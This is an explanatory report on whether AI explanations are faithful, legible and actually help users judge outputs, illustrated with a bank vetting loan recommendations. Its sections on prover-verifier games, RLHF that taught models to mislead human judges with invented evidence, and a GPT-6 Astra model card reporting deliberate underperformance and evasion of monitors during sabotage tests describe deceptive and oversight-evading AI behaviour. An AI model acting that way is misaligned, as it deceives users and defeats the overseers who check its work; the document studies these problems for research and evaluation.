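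Training usually lowered accuracy on the original task by only one or two percentage points. Hase and Potts didn't reward correct answers during training and suspect that doing so would remove the loss. Size alone did not make the models more candid, since Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both started with a G-mean of 35 on unfamiliar hints. After training, the small model reached 61 and the large one 70. This is encouraging for developers of large models, though the 30-billion-parameter model did about as well as the largest.

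### Training a model on measurements of itself

Hase and Potts judge a trace by whether it predicts behaviour. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also used measurements taken inside the network. They ran experiments on a target model, recorded the results, and trained a copy of that model, the explainer, to state those results in words when asked.

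Researchers used the experiments to answer three kinds of question. First, they asked what sort of text, such as the names of cities, activates a given pattern inside the network. Second, they asked what happens when part of the network's activity is replaced. For example, while the target model completes "Paris is the capital of", a researcher can insert activations from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the answer changes to Italy. Third, they asked whether removing a line such as "Hint: A" changes the answer to a multiple-choice question.

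For the last two questions, an explanation had to match the experiment exactly, giving both whether the answer changed and what it changed to. These are the shares that did, with Qwen3-8B as the target:

| Explainer | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model said only 8.6 per cent of the time that a hint had made a difference, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint changed about half the answers. Nearly all of the ability therefore came from training, which needed fairly little data. In the task of describing patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of that model trained on 0.8 per cent of the examples reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores.

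Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, because a trained copy of the target model explained it better than a different model did. But their results on internal patterns suggest that the advantage may come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, described the patterns in Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse on most measures, but improved when the researchers first trained it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own. The distinction makes little practical difference to a developer, since a copy of the target is the obvious choice either way.

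The target model's weights never change under this method, so its accuracy does not fall, but the bank would have to run the explainer as a second model beside it. The explainer would only predict the effect of the manager's note, whereas rerunning the file without the note would measure it. The explainer is most useful for deciding which of a hundred passages in a file to test by rerunning the file without them. Li and colleagues want such reports validated by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. They also tested hints on answers that the target gave immediately, so the 83.4 per cent figure may not hold for a model that reasons at length before it answers.

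### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

A loan officer may care less about how a model reached a figure than whether the figure is right. If the model calculates that a bakery can afford €900 a month, its working needs to be clear enough for her to notice a mistake. Legibility is separate from faithfulness, which is whether the working shows how the model actually reached the figure, because a reader can check a clear proof without knowing how anyone found it.

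Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first showed that training can make a model's solutions hard to follow. They rewarded a GPT-4-family model at OpenAI only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

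To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues set models against each other in a game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores them.

| Player | What earns a reward |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones |
| Helpful prover | Correct solutions that the verifier scores highly |
| Sneaky prover | Incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly |

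The players train in turns. The sneaky prover finds a style of wrong solution that the verifier accepts, and in the next round the verifier trains on examples of it. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that the verifier can still tell apart from the sneaky prover's. In theory, the game should end with a verifier that accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and rejects every incorrect solution from any prover (soundness), though real models only approach this.

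The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem:

- if V′ is positive and the answer suits the role, the reward is V′;
- if V′ is positive and the answer doesn't suit the role, the reward is −V′;
- if V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

Suppose the average score is 1.0 and a correct solution scores 1.6. The helpful prover gains 0.6 for it, and the sneaky prover would lose 0.6. Either prover loses a full point for a solution that scores 0.9, even if the answer suits its role, so convincing the verifier is the first priority for both. A variant that prioritised giving the right kind of answer trained less well, perhaps because the two provers soon wrote in such different styles that the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

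Kirchner and colleagues found that the results carried over to people. By the last round, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the original model, while the prover had become much better at mathematics. The contractors found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot in later rounds, though that result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked well when the verifier's initial training had used a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

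Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost in making solutions clearer a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 20 percentage points. The model trained in the prover-verifier game was about 60 per cent accurate, while the one trained only to be correct was about 80 per cent accurate. Few users would accept about twice as many mistakes in exchange for clearer solutions.

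The tax may arise because the same written steps have to help the model find the answer and help a reader follow the solution. The steps that help the model most may not be those that help a reader. Kirchner and colleagues suggested leaving one model's reasoning unconstrained and training another model to write up the solution. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for accuracy and left it unchanged while they trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a verifier could check. The translator lost reward if it changed the solver's answer or made a wrong solution look convincing.

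| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for accuracy | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained in the game | 22.3% |

The separate translator removed nearly all of the tax in this experiment. However, the models were small and old, and the single prover did much worse than in the original study. Kim and Lee acknowledge that it couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of the gap. They observed only that the translations became shorter and more structured, and didn't test them on people. The experiment therefore shows that the method preserves accuracy, but not how much legibility it adds.

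Kim and Lee call a translation faithful when it gives the same answer as the solver. This is a much weaker standard than reporting how the solver reached its answer, because the translator could substitute different reasoning. That does no harm in a calculation, but it can when the answer is a recommendation to refuse a loan. The solver could have followed the manager's note while the translator wrote a clear and correct account of the bakery's falling profits. The bakery would then be given the wrong reason, and checking each line of the explanation would not reveal it. Legibility training also needs problems with known answers so that the game can reward the right player, and a bank has no known answers for the businesses it refused.

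### Networks with most of their connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers tried to make the network itself easier to follow, which training a model to write better explanations does not do. In an ordinary language model, each neuron, a unit that combines many numbers into one, connects to many others. Each connection has a weight, and a weight of zero means there is no connection. The researchers trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

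They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple skills, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find a circuit, they switched off as many parts of the network as they could, by fixing each at its average value, while it still did the task well. The remaining parts formed the circuit, and removing only those parts badly damaged performance. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

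A person can follow the whole circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

Another circuit determines how many square brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and their test confirmed it. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because it predicted a failure that nobody had been looking for.

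Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. If an ordinary model cost one cent per loan file, an equally capable sparse one would cost between €1 and €10. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the model easier to read but worse at predicting code.

When Gao and colleagues enlarged a model but kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, it became both more capable and easier to interpret, so the trade-off between the two improves with scale. But they have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. Labour is also a limit, since each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day, and one was still only partly clear.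 The circuits behind a loan recommendation would presumably be far larger than those behind a quotation mark.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. Automated methods of this kind could reduce the labour, but not the amount of computation required.

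Gao and colleagues therefore see sparse models mainly as tools for studying other models. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translation layers between them. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, which made it much more likely to write the other mark. A second attempt with a different signal had a weaker effect. If researchers can make the method work for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, a developer could keep an efficient model and still examine part of it.

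Concept-bottleneck language models restrict the information that passes through the network, not the number of connections. Developers choose a list of named concepts and train one layer to score them, and the rest of the network has to work from those scores. For the bakery, the list might include "falling profits" and "missed payments". A loan officer could read the scores, set "falling profits" to zero and see whether the recommendation changed.

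The list also limits what the model can use. If it omits seasonal trade, the model can't consider that bakeries in seaside towns earn most of their money in summer. Developers can add an unlabelled channel for everything the list omits, but then the manager's note could affect the answer through that channel without changing any named score. A score may also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, so the bank would have to test the labels as carefully as any other explanation.

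### When people reward what convinces them

Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model trains to earn high predicted ratings. If raters overlook certain kinds of mistakes, this process can teach the model to make them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the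 model before or after the training.

For the reading task, the researchers tried rewards from two models, one of people's judgements on that task and one of general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings for programs. They had found that judges mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

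| Training | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judges' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly improved. When the models were trained on the task ratings, judges who had to choose between two verdicts were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

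The judges' comments and the outputs suggest why this happened. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained one's was more persuasive. One judge said they agreed with a wrong answer because of the statistics it cited. The trained model also argued consistently for its choice, while the untrained one sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Programs written after training had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so judges gave up reading them and ran tests. One of these programs passed every test that its judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent but usually failed a judge's first test.

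Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Judges spent as long on the trained models' outputs as on the others, and between 71 and 90 per cent of judges, depending on the task, made more errors after the models were trained. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, not reinforcement learning in general. This also fits Kirchner and colleagues' finding that a reward for correctness alone can make solutions hard to read. Unreadable solutions and persuasive wrong ones are different problems, and fixing one may not fix the other.

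The study's models had about seven billion parameters and are now old, and its judges worked under tight time limits. The programming result also depends on a stand-in for human ratings. The study's percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to current assistants, which developers train with many other kinds of reward. The mechanism doesn't depend on the models' age, though. A bank that trained its chatbot on customers' ratings of the chatbot's explanations would reward replies like the one about the applicant's debt, which she found reasonable.

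Rewarding a reasoning trace for its appearance can also make it less informative, because a model can learn to write acceptable text without changing what it does. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any training pressure on the trace may encourage a model to hide its intentions, and they give this as another reason to train a separate translator. Hase and Potts do put pressure on the trace, but they reward it for predicting what the model actually did, so a trace that looks candid gets no reward if the prediction fails. This protection covers only the influences that developers think to test.

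### GPT-6 Astra

Traces can also become less informative from one version of a product to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can tell what a model is doing from its trace. Astra's model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" and lower monitorability at most lengths of output.

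According to OpenAI, Astra can control the content of its trace better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI infers from this that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a monitor can read any plan the model has to write down.

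These results come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the flagging system relied partly on traces, some of that drop could be because Astra's traces reveal less. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, but also concludes that developers need ways to audit a model without relying on its trace.

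Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, networks that can pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token, so more of the computation can happen without leaving any text. The experts Fortune spoke to mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps at all, rather than that it had already made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

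A bank can't set such a standard, and it seldom sees the full trace. But before it moves to a new version of the model, it can use old loan files to run the hint test on the model's explanations. If the new version recommends loans more accurately but discloses fewer of the planted notes, the bank will know how much disclosure it would lose by switching.

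## Testing whether users judge better with an explanation

An explanation can be true and clear and still not help a loan officer who reads it. She may skim it, or assume the recommendation is sound because it comes with an explanation. To find out whether the explanation improves her decisions, the bank has to show her both right and wrong recommendations and record which she accepts.

### Counting what people accept

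Suppose the bank takes 100 old loan files on which its model is right 70 times and wrong 30 times. It randomly divides its officers into two groups. One group sees only the model's recommendation, and the other also sees an explanation. With invented figures, the average officer's results might look like this:

| Officers saw | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct decisions |
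|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 56 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 68 of 100 |
| Recommendation and explanation | 63 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 68 of 100 |

Officers who saw the explanation accepted 14 more recommendations, but half of those were wrong, so they made no more correct decisions than before. The total number of acceptances doesn't show this, so researchers count acceptances of right and wrong recommendations separately. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Error recovery is the share of wrong outputs that a user rejects and replaces with the right answer. The explanation lowered this share from 12 in 30 to 5 in 30.

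The two rates determine how often users are right overall:

accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × E

In this formula, a is the system's accuracy, R is the share of correct outputs that users accept, and E is error recovery. For the officers without an explanation, the formula gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.68. An officer who accepted everything without reading it would score 0.70, so neither group's judgement improved on the model's accuracy.

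Researchers set the system's accuracy by choosing the test cases, and they include many that it gets wrong. If the system were right 99 times in 100, someone who accepted every answer would look like an excellent judge, and every kind of explanation would seem to work. But people may be more alert in an experiment with many errors than at work, where errors are rare.

### Why ratings are not enough

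An officer may rate an explanation highly because it reassured her about a mistake. Asking officers whether they trust the system or find its explanations helpful is therefore no substitute for testing their judgement, though it would cost less. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw a single response from a language model rated it as equally trustworthy whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful.

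Confidence can also rise while accuracy stays the same. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles each. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing, which the students had to choose from eight options. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer and finally an explanation, and they could change their own answer after seeing each. The explanation was either a few lines of text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the areas that most affected the score of DCNet, a network built for such puzzles.

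| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but did not make them more confident. The explanation slightly raised their confidence, an effect unlikely to be due to chance, but did not improve accuracy. A developer who measured only confidence would have wrongly concluded that the explanations worked.

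Cohen and colleagues also checked whether explanations helped when the AI was wrong. In those cases participants were right 33.7 per cent of the time both before and after reading the explanation. With only 27 participants, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. Participants had also committed to an answer twice before they saw the explanation, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

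When the AI's answer conflicted with their own, the people who had initially been least confident adopted it 82 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for those who had been most confident. A confident officer may therefore ignore a good recommendation, and an unsure officer may accept a bad one, whatever the explanation contains.

### What earlier experiments found

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) examined whether explanations help a person and an AI system make better decisions together. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The officers in the invented example did the same.

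According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues showed that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone does. There are exceptions, and the 2026 paper mentions an experiment at a public art festival in which explanations helped visitors with a mushroom-picking task.

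These explanations were mostly charts, scores or rules. A language model writes fluent prose to support whatever answer it has given, so the older results may not apply. Readers may find prose easier to check than a chart, or only more convincing.

### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

Cohen and colleagues ran two larger experiments in which each person saw one kind of support from the start. In both, every participant with AI support answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

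The first of these used visual puzzles again, with 100 students in five groups of 20. Students without AI support got 24.6 per cent right. The four groups with support scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no statistically significant differences among them. Accepting every AI answer would have scored 60 per cent, so none of these groups gained much from using their own judgement.

Students who read a language model's explanations accepted 84.2 per cent of right answers but recovered from only 16.2 per cent of wrong ones. Another group, who saw how DCNet had divided its probability among the eight options, accepted 75.8 per cent of right answers and recovered from 37.5 per cent of wrong ones. The result seems to favour showing probabilities, although the differences in recovery just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). Cohen and colleagues also chose the ten puzzles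 separately for each group, to keep the number of AI errors equal, so the puzzles may account for part of the difference.

A simple rule would have scored 69.5 per cent, higher than any group. It accepted DCNet's answer if the two most probable options were more than ten percentage points apart, and otherwise used the student's answer. The rule recovered from 31.2 per cent of DCNet's errors, slightly fewer than the students had, but it accepted 95 per cent of the right answers. Cohen and colleagues calculated the score from the answers of students who had seen the probabilities, so the rule still needs a test with new participants. The result suggests that deciding when to ask a person can matter more than deciding what to show them.

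The other experiment used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each question asks the reader to reason about a written argument. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, its own explanations and its probabilities, and the expert explanations were based on a commercial study guide. Eighty students took part, again in groups of 20.

| Students saw | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
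|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped students accept more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones, as explanations should. The students who saw them were also the only group to score above the 60 per cent they could have got by accepting every answer. Even so, they failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

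The gain of 24 percentage points in accuracy is large enough to take seriously even though the groups were small. A more serious limitation is that the experiment included only four wrong answers, so the recovery rate depends on how convincing ChatGPT-5 happened to be about those four. If an obvious slip in one explanation had led every student to recognise that answer as wrong, that question alone would have contributed 25 percentage points to the rate.

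Cohen and colleagues also report exactly the same test result for differences in error recovery as for differences in accuracy. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one of the two may be a copying error. They report separate pairwise tests for accuracy, in which the AI's explanations beat every other kind of support.

The content of the explanations may matter more than who wrote them. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four options, including those it rejected, so a student could compare the case for the AI's choice with the case for the others. Most assistants justify only the answer they have given. An explanation that covers only a bank's reasons for refusing a loan may not bring the same benefit.

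### Fifty right answers and fifty wrong ones

Palod and colleagues, at Arizona State University, tested people who had to rely on the explanation because the problems were too hard for them. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each one eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, which was right on four and wrong on four. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgment.

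The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of that trace by a different model. The other two groups saw an explanation that another model wrote after the fact, which argued that the answer was right for one group and gave arguments both for and against it for the other.

The table converts the published rates into the number of answers that users would accept if the AI gave 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones:

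| Users saw | Right answers accepted, of 50 | Wrong answers accepted, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30 | 27 |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 38 | 27 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 33 | 26 |
| Answer and argument for it | 37 | 29 |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 34 | 23 |

People who saw only the answer could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. A one-sided argument led users to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones. Arguments for and against the answer led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

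In their abstract, Palod and colleagues describe reasoning traces as "persuasive but not informative" and conclude that arguments for and against are the only kind of explanation that helps users tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support that conclusion for traces. Readers of a trace accepted about seven more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was the same with arguments for and against, but only 6 points with the answer alone. About 60 per cent of verdicts were correct with either kind of explanation, and 53 per cent without one.

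Palod and colleagues also write that traces increased false trust compared with the answer alone. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

By their own figures this was 47.3 per cent with the answer alone and 41.9 per cent with the trace, so it fell.

Arguments for and against still have an advantage if accepting a wrong answer costs more than rejecting a right one. Suppose the first mistake costs €2 and the second €1. Over the 100 answers, mistakes would cost about €63 for users who read the arguments for and against, €67 for users who read the trace, and €74 for users who saw only the answer. If both mistakes cost €1, the total would be about €40 with either the arguments or the trace.

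The significance tests leave most of this unresolved. Palod and colleagues compared each group only with the one that read arguments for and against, so they never tested the trace against the answer alone. Arguments for and against led to more correct verdicts than the answer alone (p = 0.032), and to fewer accepted errors than the one-sided argument (p = 0.017). The two-sided arguments did not differ significantly from the trace on any measure of judgement. Only two of the twelve comparisons of people's verdicts were significant, and neither would remain so after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore gives reasonable grounds for trying two-sided arguments, but it doesn't establish that they work better than traces.

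Participants' ratings of helpfulness were a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. They found the one-sided argument helpful in 83 per cent of cases, although its readers accepted the most wrong answers. They found the trace helpful in only 56.5 per cent of cases. When they did, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and 56 per cent of their verdicts were correct, but when they did not, they accepted only 36 per cent of the answers and 67 per cent of their verdicts were correct. Readers may have taken a muddled trace as a warning that the model was struggling. If so, tidying up a trace could remove a useful clue. Readers of the summary did accept fewer right answers than readers of the trace, but the difference is too small to be conclusive.

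The benefit also depended on what users already knew. When people said they knew the answer immediately, they judged best with no explanation, getting 80 per cent of their verdicts right. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, they got 47 per cent right with the answer alone, 57 per cent with arguments for and against, and 59 per cent with the trace. These subgroups are small, but an experienced loan officer may well need a different display from a trainee.

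### Persuasive wording

A language model can argue a case mildly or forcefully, and a company might prefer forceful explanations if they lead more users to follow its system. Marusich and colleagues tested how the forcefulness of explanations affected 320 people, in eight groups of 40. Participants saw a short description of a person and predicted either whether that person earned more than a certain income or whether they would pass a course. GPT-4o also made a prediction for each case and was right about 70 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Some participants saw only its prediction, while others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

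Before the experiment, Marusich and colleagues registered the hypotheses that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanation styles, or between any style and the prediction alone. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with only the prediction. The extremely persuasive style increased reliance less than the neutral one, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

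Even a plainly worded explanation that isn't manipulative may therefore lead users to follow the system more often.

More reliance on a system that is usually right should improve decisions slightly, even if users can't tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. If the AI is right 70 times in 100 and an explanation makes people accept an extra tenth of both its right and its wrong predictions, they accept seven more right ones and three more wrong ones, a net gain of four correct decisions. Marusich and colleagues saw no such gain. When they analysed right and wrong predictions separately, they found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong ones. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the study could easily have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, so the finding needs to be replicated.

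People also took much longer to respond after reading extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only when the whole text had appeared. Fewer people outperformed the AI when explanations were persuasive (37 of 160) than when they were neutral or absent (49 of 160), but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The format people prefer

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for presenting the same solution in a study with 50 participants. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in each format and kept 27 that it solved correctly every time. They then planted a single mistake in some of the solutions, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants looked for mistakes without knowing which solutions contained one, and later chose a favourite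 format.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | Located the planted mistake | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| One of several solutions, with the share that agreed | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

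The most popular format was one of the worst for finding mistakes. Plain steps were the best, and were also among the favourites. More participants named a third format, in which the model broke the problem into smaller questions, as the best for evaluating an answer critically than named any other. With this format they located most of the mistakes, but they also reported mistakes in a fifth of the correct solutions. A loan officer who did the same would waste time on sound recommendations or overrule them.

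Participants were better at judging how easy each format was to understand. They rated plain steps the easiest, at 4.12 out of 5. A bank might therefore learn more about its displays by asking officers "Could you follow this?" than "Which do you like best?", though it would still have to count their mistakes.

These figures are rough. Each participant checked only one solution per format, with or without a mistake, so every percentage in the last two columns comes from fewer than 50 judgements. The difference between 7.7 and 20.8 per cent may be due to about three people. Some mistakes were also harder to find than others. On the general-knowledge problems, Lim and colleagues could plant mistakes cleanly in only two formats, the series of smaller questions and the template. Some of the differences may therefore reflect the mistakes rather than the layout.

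### Whether the reader can check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have proposed a reason why explanations seldom help. According to Lim and colleagues, their paper *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if the user can use it to check the answer. Suppose the bank's model recommends refusing the bakery's loan because profits fell by 30 per cent. If the explanation cites the page of the accounts with both years' figures, the officer can check the claim in a minute. If it mentions only "a weakening financial position", she can only judge whether that sounds right.

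Lim and colleagues add a condition from Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people check an answer only when checking is easy enough. A reference to page 4 of the accounts may help the officer, but a list of 60 references probably won't.

Several of the results fit this proposal. An LSAT question contains the whole argument, so a student can check each sentence of an explanation against it. In the visual puzzles, a student had to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions before checking it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why explanations helped on the LSAT questions but not on the puzzles. A description of a student's family and study habits cannot confirm that he will pass, so participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment could not verify the predictions, however good GPT-4o's arguments for them were.

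The most direct support comes from an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues summarise. Explanations from a language model made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanations contained inconsistencies. Readers can check a source, and they can tell from an inconsistency that something is wrong without checking further.

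Other results fit less well with the idea that explanations help because users can check them. The expert explanations of the LSAT questions were also in words, and students could compare them with the same arguments. Yet students who read them scored 17 percentage points lower than students who read the AI's explanations. If being able to check the text were all that mattered, the two kinds should have helped about equally. Palod and colleagues also chose exam problems that were too hard for participants to verify, but people who couldn't solve a problem still seemed to judge the AI's answer better with a trace or with arguments on both sides.

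A weaker version of the proposal can account for the exam problems. In this version, an explanation might help if it gives the reader any evidence that differs between right and wrong answers. A page reference lets her check a fact, and a confused trace shows her that the model was struggling. A fluent argument for whatever answer the model has given does neither. This version could explain the results so far, but it is harder to refute, because a researcher can nearly always find such a clue after an explanation has worked.

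Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their two tasks differed in the models, the quality of the explanations and the probabilities as well as the subject, so comparing the tasks can't isolate one cause. A better test would keep the questions, answers and reasons the same and change only how easily readers can check them. For the bakery, one group of officers would read that profits had fallen by 30 per cent, and another would read the same sentence with the two figures and a page number. If Fok and Weld are right, the second group should reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, and this advantage should disappear if the officers can't open the accounts.

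### A protocol for the bank

The bank can run a similar experiment before it gives officers a new kind of explanation:

1. Choose old files for which a correct decision is known, and run the current version of the model on them. Select a fixed number of right and wrong recommendations, with many different kinds of error.
2. Show every officer the same files, but randomly vary what accompanies them: nothing, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with an explanation.
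3. Decide in advance which comparison matters most. It should usually be between the explanation and the recommendation alone, since an explanation may appear to help when the recommendation did all the work.
4. Reward correct decisions, and record each decision, the time it took and the officer's confidence.
5. Report how many right recommendations officers accepted and how many wrong ones they corrected, and compare the total with what they would have scored by accepting everything.
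6. Repeat the experiment when the model or the form of its explanations changes.

The first step is the hardest for a lender, because it can't know whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a sound loan can still end in default if the borrower falls ill. The bank can avoid relying on outcomes by planting errors, as Lim and colleagues did. For example, it could take a file on which experienced officers agree and alter a figure in the model's analysis so that the recommendation becomes wrong. It would leave the accounts unchanged so that an attentive officer could find the error.

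The bank also needs more decisions than most of these experiments had. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

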